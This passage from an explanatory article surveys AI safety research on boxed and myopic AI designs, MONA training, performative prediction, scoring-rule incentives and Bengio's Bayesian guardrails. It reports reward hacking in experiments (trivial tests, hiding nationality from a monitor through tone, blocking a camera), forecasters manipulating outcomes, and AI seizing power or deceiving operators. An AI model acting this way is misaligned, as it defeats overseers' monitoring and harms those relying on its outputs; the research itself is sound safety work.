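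Christiano thought BoMAI's main practical weakness was that it would give answers that look good to a person but may not be good. People who relied on it could then fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI aims for correctness only as far as the operator can recognise it. They consider deception inside the room safe enough to correct by trial and error. Operators could test a proposal outside the room, learn from its failure and return better prepared, or use a separate episode to ask for the best argument against it.

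Dai pointed out that the counterargument would also be optimised to convince. People would then need an argument against the counterargument, and so on. If each argument had three plausible replies, five rounds would produce 243 lines of argument to check.

One way to automate that search is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. In an ordinary debate, either AI could gain by seizing power and deciding the result itself. Cohen and colleagues would remove that incentive by putting both AIs in the sealed room with the judge and making both lose if the door opened early. Debate would still require that exposing a misleading argument be easier than making one, and Dai and Cohen found no proof that it is.

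Another variant rewards BoMAI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states a probability, c, that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log(c) if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't, which is a proper scoring rule. BoMAI learns about outcomes from a log of past events, and its model assumes that its actions don't affect the log's contents. This is epistemic boxing in the strict sense, because BoMAI can't plan to rig a log it believes it can't affect. However, an operator who learns something useful may go out and change the outcome, and the model would then be wrong. The physical box is still necessary, since without it BoMAI could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

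### What happens before the limit

A guarantee of safety in the limit is of little use if something goes badly wrong first. Christiano argued that such a guarantee is fairly easy to prove if one assumes that no earlier mistake is irreversible. Whenever a wrong model leads BoMAI to try something new, the result counts against that model, so the model can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times, even without special treatment of memory.

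Cohen replied that he wanted BoMAI to reject dangerous plans without having to try them. That would be an advantage, since a single successful attempt to seize power might be irreversible. But the theorem describes only what eventually happens, so it doesn't show that BoMAI avoids every such attempt before then.

The first draft penalised models that took a long time to run, but ignored the time needed to write out their descriptions. Christiano showed that a program could exploit this by calculating its predictions for many episodes in advance and storing them in a table. He estimated that the penalty would start to work only after an impractically large number of episodes. Cohen accepted the objection. He also thought there was about a one-in-five chance that programs simulating intelligent beings with their own aims would come to dominate the draft's predictions. He revised the prior,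 and the version published in 2020 used the memory penalty instead.

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before BoMAI becomes reliably unambitious. BoMAI should learn early, perhaps during episodes led by the mentor, that rewards stop when the door opens. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for crude escape plans but less reassuring about the memory-cell model, which makes the same prediction about rewards except when somebody later changes the memory.

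### Short-sighted training in practice

No computer can run BoMAI, but developers can train existing systems to be short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method is meant to prevent multi-step "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

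Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to higher rewards later. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. It must not depend on what happens afterwards. The trained system can therefore still learn to make plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

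Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, under MONA, each action carries a control incentive only over the state and rewards of its own step, whereas ordinary training also creates control incentives over all later steps. MONA still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer, as BoMAI does with its operator. BoMAI can plan across a whole conversation, while MONA's training gives no credit for anything beyond the current step.

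The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held over ten training runs of each method.

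In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained system almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to describe identical finances more negatively for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions got much worse, which confirmed that it was using this hidden signal. MONA's decisions didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

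However, the monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained system still hid it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gained 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, since the second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they found a planning horizon at which it succeeded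 without cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game, where they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. Neither method produced stable collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive. The successful tests involved two-step tasks or a tiny grid, so they show that MONA can work but not how well it handles long, realistic tasks.

The protection failed when approval depended on results. In a version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval. The trained system learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Using a prediction market for the approval could cause a similar problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

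MONA also gives up some performance. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not have approved it. MONA can still improve on its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly predicts how much reward that expert would go on to earn after each action. But ordinary training will usually earn more of the measured reward.

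Short-sighted training also doesn't rule out every bad plan. A system can learn the first part of a harmful strategy because that part happens to earn a high reward by itself, or it may pursue a goal it learned elsewhere in training. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that returns hard-coded answers to pass its tests. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be a severe limit for a system much more capable than people. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for most current systems, where they think better monitoring is usually enough. They would consider it where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

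## Predictors whose answers change what they predict, 2020 to 2023

Myopia gives no protection when a forecast changes the very outcome it predicts, because the effect arrives before the score does. An invented bank shows what can happen. If nobody publishes a forecast, the bank has a 15% chance of a run this month. If a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast, p, some depositors react by withdrawing their savings, and the chance becomes

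f(p) = 0.15 + 0.8p.

An AI that doesn't account for its own influence forecasts a risk of 0.15, which would be right if nobody read the forecast. Publication raises the risk to 0.27. If there are many such banks, the engineers soon see that runs are more common than the AI forecast. They retrain it on the results, and it starts to forecast 0.27, which raises the risk to 0.366. After the next retraining it forecasts 0.366, and the risk rises again. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.75, the fixed point, where the forecast and the risk agree. After 19 rounds the forecast is within one percentage point of it.

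Now suppose the AI knows how depositors react and picks the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, counting its own influence. That error is

f(p) · (1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the run is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true risk. At the fixed point the second part is zero, but the run is still uncertain, so the expected error is 0.1875. A forecast of 1 raises the risk to 0.95. The second part is then 0.0025, but the run is so likely that the first part is only 0.0475. The total is 0.05, which is lower than at the fixed point, so the AI announces that a run is certain.

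| Forecaster | Forecast | Risk after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.2115 |
| The same, retrained once | 0.27 | 0.366 | 0.2413 |
| The same, retrained twice | 0.366 | 0.443 | 0.2526 |
| At the fixed point | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimising through its influence | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.2115 |

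The counterfactual oracle learns only from forecasts that nobody read, so its forecast stays at 0.15 however often the engineers retrain it. When the newspaper publishes that forecast, it is always 12 percentage points too low. But depositors are much better off with that error than with the accurate forecast of 0.75, because printing 0.75 makes a bank run five times as likely as printing nothing.

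### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of this kind of feedback. Their examples include traffic forecasts that change which roads people take, and lenders who charge risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the broader claim that performative effects occur whenever a model's predictions concern people.

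The theory separates two meanings of "best". A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. It is performatively stable if, on the data that its own use produces, no other model would do better. In the bank example, 1 is optimal and 0.75 is stable. A forecast of 1 isn't stable because it makes the risk 0.95, and against that risk a forecast of 0.95 would score better.

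Retraining looks for stable models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the influence, or how far the data shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the bank's ε is 0.8, so each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.8, as in the table.

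If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, which fits a bank with a nervous regulator, a forecast probability of a run of at least 0.5 triggers a rescue that prevents the run, while any lower forecast makes a run certain. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is 0.5, even though it ensures that no run happens.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest. This can help, for example, when warnings lower the risk they predict, so that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.9 leads to a risk of 0.1, so the next forecast is 0.1 and the risk returns to 0.9. Pooling the two rounds gives an average risk of 0.5, the fixed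 point.

Real engineers also have limited data. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough samples in each round, retraining very probably gets close to the stable point and stays there. This guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, so it doesn't cover the bank. The bank's forecasts would still rise to about 0.75 and then fluctuate around that value.

They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak. The bank's influence is too strong for this result to be much use, since the theorem allows a gap of 0.8 between two probabilities, and the actual gap is 0.25. Finding the optimum can also be hard. The bank's expected error is 0.15 + 0.5p − 0.6p², which is highest at a forecast of about 0.42 and falls on either side. A system that started at 0.15 and improved its score in small steps would therefore move down to 0 and leave the risk at 0.15,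 while one that started at 0.5 would move up to 1. Both systems exploit their influence, but only the second does any damage, and the designers cannot tell from the objective which they will get.

A falling error is a poor test of whether retraining is working. In the table, the expected error rises for the first three rounds because the forecasts push the risk towards 50%, where a run is hardest to predict.

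### Why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

Perdomo and colleagues take the loss function as given. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether a better scoring rule could restore honesty. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is released, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

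The recipe given earlier builds a proper scoring rule from a convex function g. For squared error on a yes-or-no event, g(p) = p² − p. When the forecast influences the event, the expected score changes with p at the rate

g″(p) · (f(p) − p) + g′(p) · f′(p).

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, since f(p) = p. For the bank at 0.75, the second is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the forecaster can improve its expected score by about 0.004 by exaggerating slightly and reporting 0.76. It would have no incentive to exaggerate only if it had no influence at that point or if g were flat there.

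Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a coincidence has probability zero if the way people react is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family. They also show that for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world in which that probability is the only honest forecast but another forecast scores better. Such worlds exist even among those that dampen a forecast's effect, as the bank does.

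Changing the scoring rule therefore doesn't solve the problem, though it can change the answer. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, so an AI would not give a probability of 1. Its highest-scoring forecast for the bank is about 0.986, which still raises the risk to 0.94.

The loss of honesty does have a limit. The best-scoring forecast can miss the true risk by at most

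f′(p) · |g′(p)| / g″(p)

when the influence f′(p) is positive. Under squared error this is the influence multiplied by the distance of the forecast from 0.5. Suppose depositors paid less attention, so that the risk was 0.6 + 0.2p. The fixed point would still be 0.75, but the best-scoring forecast would be 0.833, when the true risk was 0.767. The error of almost 7 points is exactly what the formula allows. In their simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues likewise found that the worst errors matched the bound for influences up to 0.5. Above that the errors shrank, because a forecast can't go beyond 0 or 1 and the outcome increasingly follows it.

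For a yes-or-no question, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a g whose slope grows exponentially. A rule just strong enough to keep the bank forecast within one percentage point of the true risk would lead the AI to say 0.80 when the risk was 0.79. But it would penalize a small misreport at a probability of two thirds about 600,000 times as heavily as the same misreport at one half, so a learning system would get almost no signal from its mistakes near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with a comparable guarantee, the penalties vary exponentially in this way.

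That remedy fails with three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can then guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. A simulation to estimate typical errors generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes and got results for 948. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These worlds were all linear and artificial, so they provide little evidence about how strongly real people react to forecasts, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to rare cases.

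An honest forecaster may also have to choose between several forecasts that would each prove accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose customers react so that this is true of 10%, 60% and 90%. Among honest forecasts, a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event always favours the highest or the lowest, because the outcome is then less uncertain. Squared error gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, so the AI has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum post on these results, one participant suggested that a single fixed point is probably safer than several. A single fixed point plausibly leaves less room for manipulation, but it can still be a bad one, as 0.75 is.

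Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend changing the training procedure instead of the rule. The procedure should treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeat with the new outcome. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a form of this in which each small update to a network ignores the effect of its forecast on the outcome. Prediction markets also end up close to fixed points, provided each trader is small. None of these methods searches for the fixed point that scores best. In the bank with three fixed points, repeated retraining goes to 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and to 90% if it is above. Whether the bank survives then depends on an arbitrary starting forecast, which is safer than having an optimiser decide but still a concern.

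*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead changes the question, asking for forecasts conditional on whatever they influence the outcome through. Suppose a forecast affects the bank only by persuading a regulator to guarantee deposits. The risk is 5% with a guarantee and 50% without one, and publishing both numbers changes neither.

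Boeken and colleagues prove that even then, ordinary proper scoring rules don't ensure honesty. If the regulator would offer no guarantee after an honest forecast, the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without a guarantee is 90%, the regulator offers one, the expected error falls to 0.0475, and nobody ever tests the false claim. They propose new scoring methods to prevent this, but concede that in practice it may be hard to justify assuming that the conditional risks don't depend on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts several forecasters in a zero-sum competition, so none of them gains an advantage from a guarantee that makes everyone's task easier.

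### Learners that find the incentive without looking for it

The optimising forecaster and the exaggerating expert both know how people will react, but a system can also exploit its influence without this knowledge. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change the distribution of their own future data. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to act on it. Otherwise the incentive is "hidden". They wanted to know which training methods reveal it.

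They built two simple environments, which they call "unit tests". In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best honest prediction for each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the first number makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number gives about 1.25.

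In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by one point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The researchers trained the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to pursue the next step's reward, an incentive its designers meant to hide.

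Ordinary training methods passed both tests. They failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the copying favoured learners that had done well, including those whose earlier moves had made their current task easier. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

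A second outer method, which adjusted the learners to maximise reward over a set number of steps, also revealed the incentive, but only when that number was greater than one. Population-based training could reveal it even with a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training was responding to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards.

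They checked this explanation without an outer loop, using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, so its estimate of each action's value also reflected the situation in which it usually took that action. This is a crude form of the evidential reasoning that worried SilentCal, arising in a learner with no beliefs about copies of itself. But the result depended on a carefully chosen starting point, without which the learner always defected.

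The third environment was a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click, and its prediction decided which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic. Readers whose interests matched the top articles came back more often, and others less often. The network's accuracy could therefore rise either because it learned more about its readers or because the readership became easier to predict.

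Krueger and colleagues built the environment so that readers changed whichever training method was used. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership faster and readers' interests more. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. To separate the effect of the method from that of skill, they compared networks that were equally accurate. Population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. The environment is a greatly simplified model of a news service, so the results are evidence about training methods, not about the size of the effect on real readers.

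Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner makes the next step easier, a different learner benefits. In the unit tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, except that small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into cooperation. In the news service, context swapping made no noticeable difference to how much readers changed when it was combined with population-based training, and it mainly hindered learning when used without that training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment become different from each other, so what works in one may not work in another.

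Swapping wouldn't help the bank either. It separates a learner from the later effects of its answers, but a forecast of a bank run changes what it predicts before any swap can take place. If a hundred towns each had a bank and a forecaster, and the publisher regularly replaced the least accurate forecasters with copies of the most accurate, those that habitually forecast 1 would gradually take over, because their average error would be 0.05, against 0.1875 for those that forecast 0.75. Consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never depend on what deployed answers bring about, is meant to rule out this danger.

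### What historical data can't settle

Training the oracle only on old records that its forecasts could not have affected, and then freezing it, may not be enough to prevent these problems. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that many different rules for choosing a forecast fit such records equally well, and that these rules give different forecasts only after people start to read the answers.

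Suppose the bank's oracle has learned from ten years of records that predate the newspaper's printing of any forecasts. It might have learned to estimate what happens if nobody reads its forecast, to find a forecast that will be true after publication, or to find the forecast that will score best. In the records, publication never affects anything, so all three rules give 0.15 and have the same loss. On the day the newspaper starts printing forecasts, the rules give 0.15, 0.75 and 1 respectively. More records of the same kind can't distinguish between the rules, just as more episodes without tampering could not rule out BoMAI's memory-cell model.

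The essay calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its forecast and the world, and concludes that nobody knows how to train one reliably. It also gives a reason to think that the third rule, score-maximising, is the least likely. Both honest reporting and score-maximising require estimating the probabilities, but score-maximising requires a further calculation that never improves the score during training. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour honest reporting, which would make a forecast of 1 less likely but would not settle whether the oracle reports 0.15 or 0.75.

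The records also don't determine whether the oracle should optimise one forecast at a time or several together. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy would gain from easy questions, as in the pump example, while one that minimises its total error would do better if people stopped asking. A third might aim to be right in hindsight, and so help an earlier forecast come true if it could. All three would perform the same on historical data. When a commenter objected that oracles are obviously myopic by default, a co-author of the essay agreed that this was more likely than not, but pointed out that nothing in the training pushes towards myopia and nobody could yet test for it.

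The essay is fairly optimistic about oracles that are myopic but aware of their influence. People won't act on a forecast if they see that doing so will have bad results, so the forecasts that come true should mostly look good to those who hear them. But the essay notes an exception for cases where it is rational for each person to do what harms everyone, such as selling shares because others are about to sell. A bank run is such a case, because each depositor who believes a forecast of 0.75 has good reason to withdraw, and withdrawing helps make the forecast true.

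Counterfactual oracles run by separate groups can still affect one another's targets, so they can reach the same point together. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and depositors react just as strongly if they can read only one of the forecasts. If the second oracle forecasts 0.15, the first must forecast 0.27, the risk once people have read the second's forecast. The second, predicting this, must forecast 0.366, and the two forecasts are consistent only if both are 0.75. According to the essay, preventing this would require each oracle to predict a world in which no oracles can exist. Randomly erasing answers can't train an oracle to do that, because such a world never appears in its data.

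### Tests on language models

Developers now train language models to forecast real events. *AlphaBet* (2026) does this using reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules. Its argument for these rules assumes that the forecasts don't affect the distribution of outcomes. That is reasonable when nobody acts on the forecasts, but it doesn't hold for the bank.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* adapts Krueger's prisoner's dilemma to language models. A commenter pointed out that such a test is hard to interpret, because a model that cooperates with its future self may only be imitating the people in its training text, who often plan ahead. Another suggestion was to run the test in an invented language, so different from anything the model has read that imitation wouldn't explain the result. The distinction matters less to a bank's depositors, since an exaggeration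 can start a bank run just as easily whether the model is imitating people or calculating the effect.

To exploit its influence deliberately, a model would need some idea of what it was going to say. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how language models behaved in nine kinds of situation, such as giving way under pressure or misusing a tool, and asked the models to predict the results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave did just as well, at 0.28. More advanced models were no better at predicting what was specific to their own behaviour.

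This is modest evidence that current models would struggle to work out their own influence precisely. It doesn't rule out a rough estimate, which requires only a general idea of what an AI forecaster would say and how depositors would respond. The epiphenomenal oracle could similarly reason about a copy without recognising itself. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, so what they had to predict partly shifted as they learned, as it did for the bank's forecaster after every retraining.

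No published test yet seems to give a language model a clear opportunity to gain by influencing the event it forecasts. In a simple test based on the bank example, researchers could train a model on outcomes that its forecasts can't affect, then tell it that its next forecast will be public and how depositors will react, and see whether that forecast is 0.15, 0.75 or close to 1.

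## Bayesian oracles that bound the risk of harm, 2024 to 2025

Most of the designs so far try to stop an oracle from gaining by influencing the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators also want to use an oracle's uncertainty as a safeguard. Their oracle helps control a second AI, which acts in the world. Before each action, the oracle estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a "guardrail" blocks it if the risk is too high. If several theories fit the data and only some of them predict harm, the guardrail can block the action because of those that do.

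Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* explains why testing an agent before release isn't enough. Tests can reveal problems, but passing them doesn't show that the agent is safe, because conditions may change after release and an AI that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out what a check on each action could guarantee. They assume a set of theories about the world, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. Each theory gives a probability for every possible observation, and a probability of harm for any action the agent might propose. They aim to calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory.

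They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Averaging everyone's estimates works well if most members agree with that person. If the right member is in the minority, only the committee's highest estimate is sure to be at least as high as the right one. However, a large committee will usually include somebody who expects a disaster, so the method must also consider how well each member's theory fits the data.

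### Three theories about a reactor

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and proposes heating a reactor to speed up production. The oracle considers three theories, which started with equal priors and now have these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor is stable | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It is slightly unstable | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
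| It is close to a runaway reaction | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The products add up to 0.0145, which is the average probability of harm. A guardrail that compares this average with a limit of 5% would allow the action. A cautious guardrail instead picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. Here that is the runaway theory, which gives an estimate of 0.60, about 41 times the average. The cautious guardrail therefore blocks the action.

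Averaging allows an action with a 60% chance of disaster if the runaway theory is true, while caution blocks an action with a 1 in 1,000 risk if the reactor is stable. Over many cases like this one, with accurate posteriors, harm would follow about 1.45% of the time, as the average predicts, but the average doesn't limit the risk at this particular plant.

### When the data are independent

For the cautious estimate, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound under these assumptions:

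- The theories can be listed one by one, and no two of them give the same probabilities for the data.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero.

The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1, with probability 1. After some finite number of observations, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm, because once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only by giving a higher probability of harm.

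Before that point the estimate can be too low. If the runaway theory were true but had a posterior of only 0.001, its product would be 0.0006. The guardrail would then use the "slightly unstable" theory and estimate the risk at 2% instead of 60%.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, which depends on how much the theories differ. If a coin is fair, it takes about 9 flips to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a theory that it lands heads 90% of the time. It takes about 226 flips to reach the same odds against a theory that it lands heads 60% of the time.

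### When the data depend on what came before

An agent that learns doesn't produce independent data, because its earlier observations affect what it does next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove another bound that drops the independence assumption and allows theories that make identical predictions. This bound still requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

In this setting the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never drops below δ times its prior, where δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. The proof shows that the reciprocal of this posterior can't rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, investors could make money on average by buying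 the stock and selling when it did.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. In that case, at every step and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) in the set.

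For the reactor, each prior was 1/3, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0167. The runaway theory's posterior of 0.02 is above that, so the theory stays in the set and the bound is 0.60. If the designers accepted 93% confidence, they could set α at 0.022, which would exclude the runaway theory and reduce the bound to 0.02. A small change in the required confidence can determine whether the guardrail treats an action as dangerous. To choose α, the designers also need a lower limit on the prior of a theory they can't identify.

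Keeping several theories also helps with the problem posed by BoMAI's memory-cell model. Suppose one theory defines "harm" as somebody getting hurt, and another defines it as the safety log recording an injury. These definitions agree while the log is accurate. The independent-data theorem assumes there are no such pairs, but the dependent-data theorem allows them, and with a small enough α the set very probably contains both theories while the log works. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

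### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each payout includes random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists.

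The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the average payout they expected from the best arm. The agent favours arms with high expected payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each pull of an arm whose average payout equals the threshold has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The chance falls to 16% if the arm's average is one point below the threshold, and to about 0.1% if it is three points below.

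Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared guardrails that used the average risk, the first theorem, the second theorem, or the true list.

With α close to 0, the dependent-data guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but also little reward. It did so even when the researchers raised the permitted risk, because it usually overestimated the danger. The independent-data guardrail, whose assumptions didn't hold here, was similarly conservative. With α close to 1, the dependent-data guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the guardrail based on average risk, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

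The theorem covers only the cautious end of that range. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024.

In another test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the bound was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when an action had a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk. The bound's high overall success rate came from safer actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

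Even a guardrail with the true list allowed many explosions when the permitted risk was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. A guardrail for a real agent that takes millions of actions would need a much stricter limit.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In the experiment, the oracle could calculate every posterior exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, "Scientist AI", that would approximate such an oracle for the real world. It is named after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

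Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, favouring those that are short and fit the data. An "inference machine" takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. It averages over the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability, unless the question specifies one.

Separating the world model from the inference machine could reduce the need for real data. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. Similarly, the world model could generate imaginary cases to train the inference machine. The researchers concede that nobody has yet made these methods work at the scale of today's largest AI systems.

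They give several reasons to expect that Scientist AI would have no goals of its own:

- **Training never rewards a change in the world.** The system learns by adjusting itself to fit a fixed set of data, with no feedback from what its answers bring about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this idea into a formal requirement, consequence-invariance.
- **Each question has one correct probability.** The system therefore can't choose among equally good answers for the sake of their effects.
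- **It keeps no memory between questions.** The same question always gets the same answer, so the system can't store a goal or a plan for later.
- **The prior penalises hidden agendas.** Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so even ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would reduce it to 1/1,024.

These reasons are strongest for a perfectly trained system. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its remaining errors might favour some outcomes over others. The data also stay fixed only until somebody retrains the system, and the world model would then have to account for the effects of its own earlier forecasts in the new data.

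Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that predictors with dangerous goals are extremely rare among all possible predictors. He compares them to winning strategies in Go, where, if one move in a hundred is good, the chance of making 100 good moves in a row at random is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. A predictor that skilfully steered people towards a goal would need similar precision, so training is very unlikely to produce one by accident. But training does produce strong Go programs because it rewards winning, so the argument holds only if nothing in training rewards steering people.

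### Forecasts that people will act on

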